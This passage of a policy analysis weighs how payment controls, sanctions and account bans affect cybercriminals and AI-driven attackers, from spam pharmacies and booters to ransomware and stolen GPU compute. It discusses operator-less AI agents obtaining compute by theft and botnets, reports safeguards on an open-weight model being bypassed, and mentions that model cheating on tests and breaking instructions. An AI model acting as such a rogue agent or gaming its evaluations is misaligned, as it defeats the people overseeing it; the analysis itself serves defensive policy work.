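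*Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) followed 25 pharmacy and 15 software programmes for two years. The researchers attempted 676 orders and completed 429. Whenever an account stopped appearing in their purchases, they checked what happened to the next order from the same programme.

| Accounts that stopped appearing | Next order used the same bank | Next order used another bank | No further order succeeded |
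|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy, no complaint (141) | 35% | 47% | 18% |
| Pharmacy, complaint (32) | 9% | 78% | 13% |
| Software, no complaint (44) | 41% | 41% | 18% |
| Software, complaint (16) | 13% | 50% | 38% |

Complaints clearly forced pharmacies to change banks, but didn't make them more likely to stop selling. Software sellers seemed more likely to stop, although 16 accounts are too few to be sure. The sellers' messages to each other are better evidence. In late 2011, one wrote on a Russian-language forum, "All OEM affiliate programs have closed", meaning the programmes that sold pirated software.

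The software campaign probably worked better because one large manufacturer targeted every programme and every replacement account. It also helped that a Latvian bank serving several of the sellers happened to collapse at about the same time. Card sales of pirated software still hadn't recovered when the study ended in mid-2012, about eight months later.

Pharmacies had more money and adapted. To keep out investigators, fourteen programmes telephoned customers before accepting some orders, and a few demanded identity documents. This also drove away real customers, and one affiliate complained that only about 10 percent of orders were now going through. Others disguised their business, and the share of pharmacy payments labelled as something else, such as groceries, rose from about 10 percent to nearly 70 percent. Two software programmes kept their accounts by dropping the products of the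 company that was complaining.

Test purchases also became harder for investigators to make over time. According to McCoy (2016), criminal payment processors had built systems to filter out these purchases and were sharing blacklists of suspicious buyers.

### PayPal and attacks for hire

A distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack knocks a website offline by flooding it with traffic. Websites called booters sell these attacks for a few dollars, and in 2014 most of them accepted PayPal.

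That spring, researchers tracked the PayPal accounts of 23 booters for about six weeks, then began reporting them to PayPal. PayPal investigated and restricted the accounts, so the owners couldn't withdraw the money. The average life of an account fell from nearly eight days to just over three. The share of booters where PayPal was unavailable at any one time rose from about 20 percent to 63 percent. Seven of the 23 closed, and most of the others switched to alternatives such as bitcoin. The researchers watched for only about seven weeks after the action began, so they couldn't tell whether the effect would last.

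*Booted* (Brunt, Pandey and McCoy) later analysed two years of leaked records from one booter, vDOS. In that time, vDOS earned over $597,000 and launched 915,000 attacks. Its income peaked at more than $42,000 a month just before PayPal acted against it in 2015. A year later, it was earning just over $20,000 a month (KrebsOnSecurity, 2017).

The switch to bitcoin made up for only part of the loss. By August 2015, monthly PayPal income had fallen by $12,458 and bitcoin income had risen by $6,360:

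share of lost income replaced = $6,360 ÷ $12,458 ≈ 51 percent

vDOS then tried other companies that could process card payments. They brought in $18,167 in September 2015, but only $1,700 the following June, probably because the companies kept discovering what vDOS sold. Pandey, Brunt and McCoy, in *Undermining Cybercrime*, found that customers who had paid through regulated companies were unlikely to switch to bitcoin. Most of the PayPal customers simply left.

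Attacks through vDOS fell by about 40 percent, from just under 100,000 a month to just under 60,000. The attack data are incomplete and there is no other booter to compare vDOS with, so something else may have caused part of the drop. vDOS had very low costs and could stay in business on half its income. It closed only in September 2016, when Israeli police arrested two men accused of running it.

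The wider booter market survived, and police in several countries began another campaign against it in December 2022. The campaign was still going on when Vu, Kristoff and colleagues assessed its effects in 2025.

### Sanctions on hosts, exchanges and mixers

PayPal could restrict the booters' accounts because they were PayPal accounts. Russian companies that serve criminals depend less directly on American firms, so governments have turned to sanctions.

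Some of these companies are "bulletproof" hosts, which rent out servers and ignore complaints about what customers do with them. In February 2025 the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Zservers, a Russian host that had supplied the ransomware gang LockBit. Dutch police took 127 of its servers offline within days. In November the same three governments sanctioned another Russian host, Media Land, which had also served ransomware gangs. There seem to be no good public figures on how long either host's customers went without servers.

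In July 2025, the US Treasury sanctioned Aeza, a hosting company in St Petersburg. Within weeks, Aeza was moving network addresses to a British company called Hypercore. This workaround had lasted about four months when the Treasury sanctioned Hypercore in November.

The blockchain analysis company Chainalysis thinks that penalties and takedowns aimed at hosts have raised criminals' costs, according to Crowdfund Insider's *On-Chain Ransomware Payments Dip Slightly but Remain Relatively Stable*. But hosting is cheap to begin with. In 2011 Levchenko and colleagues found bulletproof virtual servers for as little as $30 a month. Even at ten times that price, a $400,000 ransom would pay for a server for more than 100 years.

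Sanctions had little visible effect on the Russian exchange Garantex for almost three years. The Treasury sanctioned it in April 2022 for handling criminals' money, but it stayed open, partly by changing its wallet addresses daily so that American exchanges wouldn't recognise them. It closed in March 2025, when police in the United States, Germany and Finland seized its servers and web addresses and Tether froze about $28 million in its wallets. A successor called Grinex was serving its customers within weeks, and the Treasury didn't sanction Grinex until August.

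Tornado Cash, a mixer on the Ethereum blockchain, was a different kind of target because nobody, including the people who wrote them, could change or switch off its core smart contracts. The Treasury sanctioned it in August 2022. Use fell sharply, then partly recovered while the sanctions were still in force. According to Elliptic, North Korean hackers went back to it in March 2024, after police had closed another mixer the hackers used.

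In November 2024 a US appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its authority. The sanctions law lets the government block property in which a foreigner has an interest. The court held that an unchangeable contract isn't property, because nobody owns it or can stop others from using it. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025, 31 months after imposing them.

The government can still act against most other targets despite the ruling. It can sanction a mixer that a company runs, and prosecutors can charge the people involved. In August 2025 a jury convicted Roman Storm, one of the developers of Tornado Cash, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but couldn't agree on two more serious charges. An AI agent without an operator may also have no owner to put on a sanctions list, but unlike Tornado Cash, it runs on servers that somebody can turn off.

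### Taking back a ransom

In May 2021 the ransomware gang DarkSide attacked Colonial Pipeline, which supplies much of the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company shut the pipeline for several days and paid 75 bitcoin, then worth about $4.4 million.

A month later the FBI seized 63.7 of those bitcoin, or 85 percent. They were worth only about $2.3 million because the price had dropped. Nobody can freeze bitcoin, but the FBI had obtained the private key to the address and could move the coins itself. The Justice Department didn't say how the FBI got the key.

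The same approach might work against an AI agent, since the agent has to keep its key somewhere it can use it, most likely on a server. Police who copied the server might find the key without having to make anyone reveal it, but they would have to find the right server before the agent spent or moved the money.

DarkSide said it was closing about a week after the attack, claiming that it had lost its servers and some of its money. A gang called BlackMatter, which investigators linked to DarkSide, appeared about ten weeks later.

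### Are ransomware victims paying less?

Ransoms come closest to a long-running measure of cybercriminals' income. The table shows the payments Chainalysis has traced and the share of victims that paid, according to Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*.

| Year | Payments traced | Share of victims paying |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | at least $567 million | 78.9% |
| 2023 | $1.25 billion | 72.2% |
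| 2024 | $892 million | 63.8% |
| 2025 | $820 million so far | 28.8% |

The 2025 total is 8 percent below the 2024 total, but the comparison is unfair because Chainalysis keeps finding payments long after a year ends. It first counted $813 million for 2024, and it expects the 2025 figure to reach $900 million, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*. Ransom income rose by about 1 percent whether one compares the first counts for both years or the current 2024 total with the total expected for 2025.

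The number of victims who paid does seem to have fallen. Claimed attacks rose by 50 percent in 2025, so:

payers in 2025 ÷ payers in 2024 = 1.5 × 28.8 ÷ 63.8 ≈ 0.68

About a third fewer victims paid, but they paid more. The median payment rose from roughly $13,000 to nearly $60,000. (Some of the claims come from gangs that exaggerate, which would make the share paying look too low.)

Most figures for 2026 show that few victims pay. Coveware, which helps victims respond to ransomware, reported that nearly 80 percent of its third-quarter cases ended without a payment (*The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails*, 2026). Trent's *Ransomware Payments and Insurance Have Created a Market That Will Not Stop* (2026) reports that GuidePoint, another negotiator, had a payment rate below 21 percent in the same quarter, and that Verizon's yearly report found 69 percent of victims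 refused to pay.

The security company Proofpoint found much higher payment rates, with 54 percent of victims paying worldwide and 58 percent in Britain, according to SC Media's *Ransomware payments fail to prevent repeat attacks, new data shows* (2026). Differences between the samples probably explain much of the gap. Coveware and GuidePoint see only victims who hire professional help, and those victims may be better at recovering without paying.

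The trend in payment size is just as unclear. Coveware's median payment in the third quarter was $400,000, up 167 percent in three months, while its average fell 45 percent to about $1 million. But Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a survey of 2,158 security and IT leaders whose organisations had been attacked, found that the median payment had fallen. The average cost of recovery had risen, so an attack can still be expensive for victims who refuse to pay.

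One explanation for why fewer victims pay is that a ransom now buys less. Many gangs steal data and threaten to publish it, often without encrypting anything. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) estimates that close to 25 percent of victims paid in the first big campaign of this kind, by the gang CL0P in 2021. At the time, victims often couldn't tell what the thieves had taken, and many thought paying would end the problem. Victims have since learned that promises to delete data are unreliable. When police broke into LockBit's systems in 2024, they found data from victims who had paid. Chats leaked from the Silent Ransom Group in 2026 included the names of several victims who had paid to keep their cases secret.

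Another explanation is police action, which Chainalysis credits along with better incident response and closer attention from regulators, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%*. Police helped break up the biggest gangs, but smaller ones took their place. *Ransomware reaches record highs in Q3* (Davison, 2026) reports that the number of victims reached a record in the third quarter of 2026, while the ten largest groups accounted for less than half of observed activity.

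There is less evidence that paying a ransom has become technically harder. Gangs still collect mostly in bitcoin, rather than in stablecoins that an issuer could freeze, according to *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025), by Chainalysis. So victims' choices probably explain more of the fall in paying victims than payment controls do.

### Britain's planned ban

A government can also make that choice for the victim. On December 3, 2026, Britain announced that it would forbid schools, councils and hospitals to pay ransoms (Cabinet Office, *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware*, 2026). The ban would also cover operators of critical infrastructure (Zorz, *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs*, 2026). It isn't law yet, but the government plans to include it in a forthcoming National Security Bill.

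Other parts of the plan have become weaker. Ministers had earlier proposed that every victim report an attack and that victims get a licence before paying. *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements* (Martin, 2026) reports that only medium and large organisations would now have to report an attack, within 72 hours of discovering it and again after 28 days, and that they would disclose a payment only after making it. Officials would therefore be unable to stop a private company's payment in advance.

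The main argument for a ban is that gangs will lose interest in victims who can't pay. A ban also spares hospital managers from negotiating under pressure, and keeps public money from funding the next attack. It should be fairly easy to enforce, because public bodies have auditors and can't easily hide a large payment.

Opponents of the ban worry about hospitals that can't restore their systems while patients are in danger. If ministers allow exceptions for emergencies, gangs will try to cause them. Gangs may also turn to private companies outside the ban, or attack public bodies anyway, because they look for weak software and find out later whose it is. In the United States, North Carolina and Florida have barred public bodies from paying since 2022, but attacks on public bodies in both states have continued.

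Cheap AI-driven attacks make it harder for any ban to deter gangs. Suppose a break-in costs $168, as in the Zero Energy test, and a victim who pays hands over $400,000. Then the attacker breaks even if one victim in about 2,400 pays:

break-even share = $168 ÷ $400,000 ≈ 0.04 percent

This estimate leaves out the cost of negotiating and laundering the money, and many victims couldn't pay that much. But even if the true cost were 100 times higher, one payment in 24 break-ins would cover it. A partial ban can still protect the organisations it covers if attackers avoid them. An AI agent could easily check whether a target is a school and, if so, attack a private company instead.

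### Would the same conditions hold for AI-driven campaigns?

The controls on spammers and booters worked best because those criminals sold to the public. Their customers wanted to pay by card or PayPal, and most didn't follow when the seller moved to a less convenient payment method. An attacker who needs compute is a buyer with a strong reason to learn a new way to pay, and it needs to find only one willing seller.

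Ransomware is closer to the older cases, because the money comes from law-abiding organisations that a government can identify and regulate. That is true whether a person or an AI agent runs the attack. The resellers of stolen AI access also need paying customers, but those customers already pay in cryptocurrency, so cutting off card payments would hardly affect the resellers.

The spam business depended on a handful of banks. A few companies sell the best AI models, a few large clouds own much of the compute, and two companies issue most dollar stablecoins, so an attacker who needs any of these also depends on a few suppliers. An attacker can avoid that dependence by running an open-weight model on stolen machines or paying a small host in bitcoin.

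Investigators could find the spammers' banks because anyone could place an order. They can't use this method on an attacker who sells nothing. They could make a test purchase from one of the attacker's suppliers, but it may lead only to a cryptocurrency address, and the supplier can create a new address for every customer at no cost. Ransomware payments are easier to trace because the gang has to tell the victim where to send the money.

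The last condition was slow replacement. The share of time that a criminal can keep working is roughly:

time in business = days an account lasts ÷ (days it lasts + days needed to replace it)

A spammer's account might last three days and take five to replace, which would leave the spammer with a working account 38 percent of the time. If an attacker instead uses a stolen API key that also lasts three days, and can find another in an hour, the figure is 99 percent, so closing accounts barely interrupts the campaign.

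Some resources that AI-driven attackers use take longer to replace than a wallet or a stolen key. These include a cloud account with a GPU quota, a verified OpenAI account and, when chips are scarce, a cluster of 50 H100s. In this respect, they are more like the spammers' bank accounts.

Even when sellers were slow to replace closed accounts, closures helped only if they continued. McCoy and colleagues concluded that closing accounts "here and there" raised sellers' costs without convincing them to quit. The software maker succeeded by watching for each new account and complaining again, and each test purchase cost it only a few dozen dollars. AI companies already ban attackers repeatedly, but each company sees only its own accounts, so an attacker who moves to another company can start again with a clean record.

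## How would attackers adapt, and which of them would be hurt most?

Some attackers can replace a closed account in an hour, while others need a week. Criminologists call this kind of switch displacement, whether it is to another supplier, payment method or means of access. Displacement limits every control, because a control can raise an attacker's cost only to the price of the next cheapest route.

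### An example with two routes

Suppose an attacker rents chips at $2 an hour (all the prices in this example are illustrative). A new payment control doubles that to $4, because the attacker now has to buy a false identity and pay a middleman. But the attacker could use stolen cloud accounts instead. Each costs $100 and provides eight chips for five hours before somebody notices:

price of stolen access = $100 ÷ (8 × 5) = $2.50 per chip-hour

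Suppose a control doubles the price of renting compute from $2 to $4, and stolen accounts provide the same compute for $2.50. The attacker switches to stolen accounts, so the control raises the attacker's cost by only 25 percent. Making the control stricter wouldn't raise that cost further, because the attacker would still pay $2.50 even if renting cost $10.

If cloud companies also get better at spotting stolen accounts and close them after two and a half hours, stolen access costs $5 per chip-hour.

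| Situation | Renting | Stolen access | What the attacker pays | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new control | $2.00 | $2.50 | $2.00 | None |
| Payment control only | $4.00 | $2.50 | $2.50 | 25% |
| Better account security only | $2.00 | $5.00 | $2.00 | None |
| Both | $4.00 | $5.00 | $4.00 | 100% |

Better account security alone does not raise this attacker's compute costs, because the attacker was renting rather than using hijacked accounts. Adding it to the payment control quadruples the cost increase that the payment control causes alone. The attacker could avoid much of that increase by running their own hardware. If that cost $3 per chip-hour, the increase with both controls would be 50 percent.

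The example may overstate how well payment controls work, because it assumes that buying starts out cheaper than stealing. For model access, that is often untrue. The reseller Poison Claude charged 5 to 15 percent of the official price, so a control that made official accounts more expensive wouldn't affect its customers. Attackers who still pay full price presumably value reliability or don't know where to find a reseller.

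### Stolen compute

A company's cloud account may come with a quota of hundreds of GPUs, so an attacker who steals access to it can use more chips than most attackers could afford. Universities and national laboratories are also attractive targets because they own large clusters and often protect them less well than companies do.

Keeping access to the chips is harder, because a sudden jump in use can get the account closed. Suppose an attacker wants 50 chips running continuously and each stolen account provides eight chips for five hours. The attacker would then need seven accounts at any moment and about 34 new ones a day, or roughly 1,000 a month. Stolen accounts therefore suit a short burst of work better than a months-long campaign, unless the attacker finds accounts that nobody is watching. This happens with API keys. Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used one for about three weeks.

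Theft also creates a victim, who has login records to show the police.

### What a botnet can run

A botnet is a network of hacked computers under one person's control. Criminals have long used botnets to mine cryptocurrency, which works because each machine can mine alone. Running a large AI model is different because the model has to fit in memory.

Take GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, so it needs about 320 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. A high-end gaming card has 24 gigabytes. An attacker would have to split the model across at least 14 hacked PCs, and each token would have to pass through all of them in turn. If each step over home internet connections takes 50 milliseconds, then:

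time per token = 14 × 0.05 = 0.7 seconds

That is about 123,000 tokens a day. An agent that normally writes 2 million tokens a day would need more than two weeks to write that many. The botnet could serve several agents at once, but each would be just as slow. The chain also breaks whenever an owner switches off a PC. If each machine is available 90 percent of the time, all 14 are available at once only 23 percent of the time (0.9¹⁴), so the attacker would need spares.

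A botnet can run many small models instead. A compressed model with 32 billion parameters takes up about 20 gigabytes and fits on one gaming graphics card, while a 7-billion-parameter model needs about 4 gigabytes. Each hacked PC could then host its own agent, though a much weaker one. The owner might notice louder fans or a game that suddenly runs badly.

Published work on botnets that run AI is mostly theoretical, so these are estimates of what is possible. Better small models would make such botnets more useful. CyberScoop's *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (2026) reports that researchers are increasingly worried about the hacking skills of cheaper, more efficient models.

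### Open-weight models on owned hardware

Attackers can use their own hardware to avoid having a cloud account closed, and open-weight models to avoid being banned by an AI company. Once a model's weights are public, its developer permanently loses the ability to monitor users or withdraw the model, as AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out.

The safeguards built into such models are weak protection. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time but failed against Claude. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai. However, the comparison hardly matters for someone who has downloaded the model and can train the refusals out of it.

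The main drawback of this route is that open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that in October 2026 GLM-5.3 had the hacking skills that the best closed models had shown six to seven months earlier. The gap is slightly smaller in the newest comparison, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). It reports that a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, whose weights came out in November, matched a closed model from June on three simulated networks. Neither could complete AISI's hardest network. So an attacker banned from every closed model would have to wait about half a year for an open-weight model with similar skills.

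The gap may be wider in real use than on tests. *How far behind are open models?*, which covers general ability and not just hacking, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, which developers can't prepare for. Open models have also struggled with long attacks. AISI found that on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. Its successor completed some multistage attacks in Irregular's tests but also broke instructions, according to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026). That is a drawback for an attacker who has told an agent to stay hidden.

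Even so, these models can already do valuable work for little money. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, used GLM-5.3 to attack six recent releases of the Firefox browser. Its maker, Mozilla, had published fixes for security flaws in them but hadn't yet sent the fixes to users. The model worked backwards from the fixes and built a web page that could steal files from anyone who visited it. The compute cost about $1,000 for each release, enough to rent a server with eight H100s for about 42 hours.

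### Buying the chips, and selling them again

One server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, more than enough for GLM-5.3. At $25,000 to $35,000 per chip, the eight chips cost $200,000 to $280,000. Kimi K3.1 Pro needs much more memory. It has the same base as its predecessor, which had 2.8 trillion parameters (Maier 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). At one byte per parameter, it would fill 35 H100s, which cost $875,000 to $1.2 million.

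Compressing a model to one byte per parameter does not necessarily make it much worse. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, ran the previous GLM model in that form and reproduced two of the developer's published scores (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026).

Owners can recover part of the price by reselling the chips:

hourly cost = (purchase price − resale price) ÷ hours used + electricity

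Suppose a chip costs $30,000 and uses about 10.5 cents of electricity an hour. An attacker who runs it for a month and then sells it for $27,000 has paid about $4.27 an hour, which is more than the $2.95 an hour it costs to rent one. If the attacker instead runs it for a year and sells it for $20,000, the cost falls to $1.25 an hour. (The resale prices are invented, and the calculations leave out the server, cooling and space.) Owning is therefore cheaper than renting for a patient attacker with enough capital, even without payment controls.

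The second-hand market also makes purchases harder to notice. Private sellers rarely have a duty to identify the buyer, and may accept cryptocurrency. Authorised resellers usually do some vetting, but resellers have been involved in many chip-smuggling cases. Financial controls can block a chip purchase only when the buyer pays, so they can't stop an attacker who bought chips before the rules changed.

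Attackers who own their hardware also need enough electricity and someone they trust to install and repair it. Eight H100s draw 5.6 kilowatts, somewhat less than a typical home car charger, so their power use wouldn't stand out. Thirty-five draw 24.5 kilowatts, more than many homes can supply continuously.

### Lenient suppliers, front companies and state support

Attackers who need ordinary servers can most easily switch to small hosts abroad, and a host that is sanctioned can start moving its business elsewhere within weeks, as Aeza did. Large numbers of GPUs are harder to find this way, since marketplaces that accept cryptocurrency may have only a few hundred H100s. Customers also risk the police seizing a supplier's machines and any records on them.

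A front company gives attackers access to far more chips, because it can sign a long contract with a large cloud company and get a quota that no anonymous customer would. It may also last longer than a stolen account, because it pays its bills and nobody complains. But setting it up takes time and leaves a trail of registration papers, bank accounts and directors, whom the police can question even if they are paid strangers.

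A government can give its hackers machines, electricity and protection from arrest without any payment passing through a foreign bank. But traffic from a government's own data centre would point back to it, so state hackers still rent or hack machines in other countries to disguise where an attack comes from. How much AI compute any government gives its hackers isn't public.

### Four attackers compared

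These routes aren't open to everyone, and an attacker with few alternatives loses more when one of them closes.

| Attacker | Dependence on purchases | Controls that matter most | Most likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| State service | Low for compute, moderate for foreign servers and domains | Identity checks at hosts and AI companies | Better evidence, sometimes a short delay |
| Organised criminal group | Moderate, with money to pay | Limits on ransom payments, freezes, checks on large GPU orders | Smaller campaigns and delay |
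| Lone offender | High, though the sums are small | Identity checks and bans at AI companies | Prevention for the unskilled, better evidence against the rest |
| Agent without an operator | High unless it can steal | Identity checks at every compute seller, combined with better account security | Prevention early on, little effect once it has spread |

#### State services

A state service can own its hardware, so payment controls can't stop it from running an open-weight model. Researchers at the security company Dream found that attackers had already used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

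State hackers have used closed models, as in the 2025 campaign with Claude Code. Losing those accounts would leave them with models months behind the newest, which matters if they need a skill that only the newest models have. Otherwise, the controls are mainly useful for the evidence they produce. If a spy agency uses the same false identity at three hosting companies, investigators can link three attacks they thought were separate.

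#### Organised criminal groups

Suppose a gang spends $100,000 a month on chips. That buys 50,000 chip-hours at the earlier example's price of $2 an hour, but only 40,000 at $2.50, so the control makes the campaign 20 percent smaller. If better account security pushed the price to $4, the campaign would be half its original size.

This assumes a fixed budget, which a successful gang doesn't have. The median ransom among Coveware's third-quarter clients was $400,000, and one payment of that size would buy all eight chips for GLM-5.3. Controls on the gang's income therefore do more than controls on its spending. A gang that can't collect or convert its ransoms eventually has to rely on the compute it already has.

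Gangs face limits on time as well as money. A gang that loses a verified cloud account may wait weeks for another with the same quota, while its members still expect to be paid.

#### Lone offenders

AI lets individual attackers do much more, so they would lose more if financial controls cut off their access to it. Axios reported in July that the security company Sygnia had described a lone hacker who used AI to carry out in 72 hours an attack that would normally take weeks. Crystal Morin of Sysdig thinks someone with no ransomware skills could repeat the JadePuffer attack.

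A person like that probably can't set up a 320-billion-parameter model or afford a server to run it. Most of the work therefore depends on an account with an AI company, and a strict identity check could prevent the attack. A more skilled offender would find a stolen key or buy a modified model with its safeguards removed. Underground marketplaces sell such models too.

Lone offenders also make mistakes, such as leaving a server exposed. They have nobody to buy things for them, so a payment in their own name is more likely to lead the police to the right person.

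#### Agents without an operator

An AI agent acting on nobody's behalf has the fewest alternatives. It can't install chips or easily register a front company, and it is unlikely to have a government's support. It would have to rely on theft, botnets and sellers who accept cryptocurrency without asking for a name. If every large seller checked identities and cloud companies closed stolen accounts quickly, the agent would have trouble finding enough chips to run a large model.

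Payment controls alone could be nearly useless against the agent, however. It is by definition good at breaking into computers, so stolen access might cost it the equivalent of 50 cents per chip-hour, compared with $2.50 for renting. In that case it would never have rented chips, and doubling the rental price would change nothing. Payment records are also less useful as evidence, because they can lead the police to a server but not to a culprit.

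Payment controls alone would hurt lone offenders most, but if account security improved at the same time, agents without an operator would be hurt most. State services would be hurt least in either case.

### The case for friction

The main argument for imperfect controls is that they delay attackers. The Firefox attack works only until users get the update. Suppose Mozilla publishes a fix and ships it to users ten days later. An attacker who needs two days to build the exploit has eight days to use it. A payment check that delays the attacker by three days would cut that to five, and an eight-day delay would prevent the attack. The same delay would matter far less for a flaw that nobody has found yet.

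An exploit is also only one step in an attack. Lambert (2026) notes in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that a hacker with the Firefox exploit still has to set up a website and get people to visit it. The website needs a server and usually a domain name, and the sellers of both can check the buyer. An attacker may get past each check, but doing so takes time and gives them another chance to make a mistake.

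Some people don't look for another way to pay when one is blocked. When the booter vDOS could no longer take PayPal payments, bitcoin replaced only about half of the lost income, although any customer could have learned to use it. Professional hackers are more determined than those customers were, but beginners may not be.

### The case that it mostly burdens lawful users

In the two-route example, a control that raises the price or cuts the quota for everyone gives the attacker an advantage over an honest startup. The startup has to pay $4, while the attacker can steal instead and pay $2.50. An identity check avoids this problem because an honest customer spends a couple of dollars and a few minutes on it.

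Defenders need the same chips and models as attackers. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A company under attack may need a lot of compute within hours, just as an attacker would, and a slow review could do harm. One critic quoted in the article thinks the benefit to defenders is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

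Lambert also doubts that the danger justifies the strongest warnings. Early in the autumn he wrote that GLM-5.3's weights had been public for more than a month with little sign of disaster, and that such models accelerate existing risks. He largely stood by this in late October, after a wave of serious software flaws came to light, but admitted he was nervous about it. A few months without a disaster is weak evidence, since attackers need time to learn a new tool.

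Whether a check is worth its cost depends on how many attackers it stops for good. Suppose a cloud company has a million customers, 100 of them attackers, and checks everyone at $1.50 each. The checks cost $1.5 million, plus about 33,000 hours of customers' time if each takes two minutes. If 80 attackers switch to stolen access and 20 give up, the company has spent $75,000 for each attacker stopped, well below a $400,000 ransom. If 99 switch, the company has spent $1.5 million to stop one attacker.
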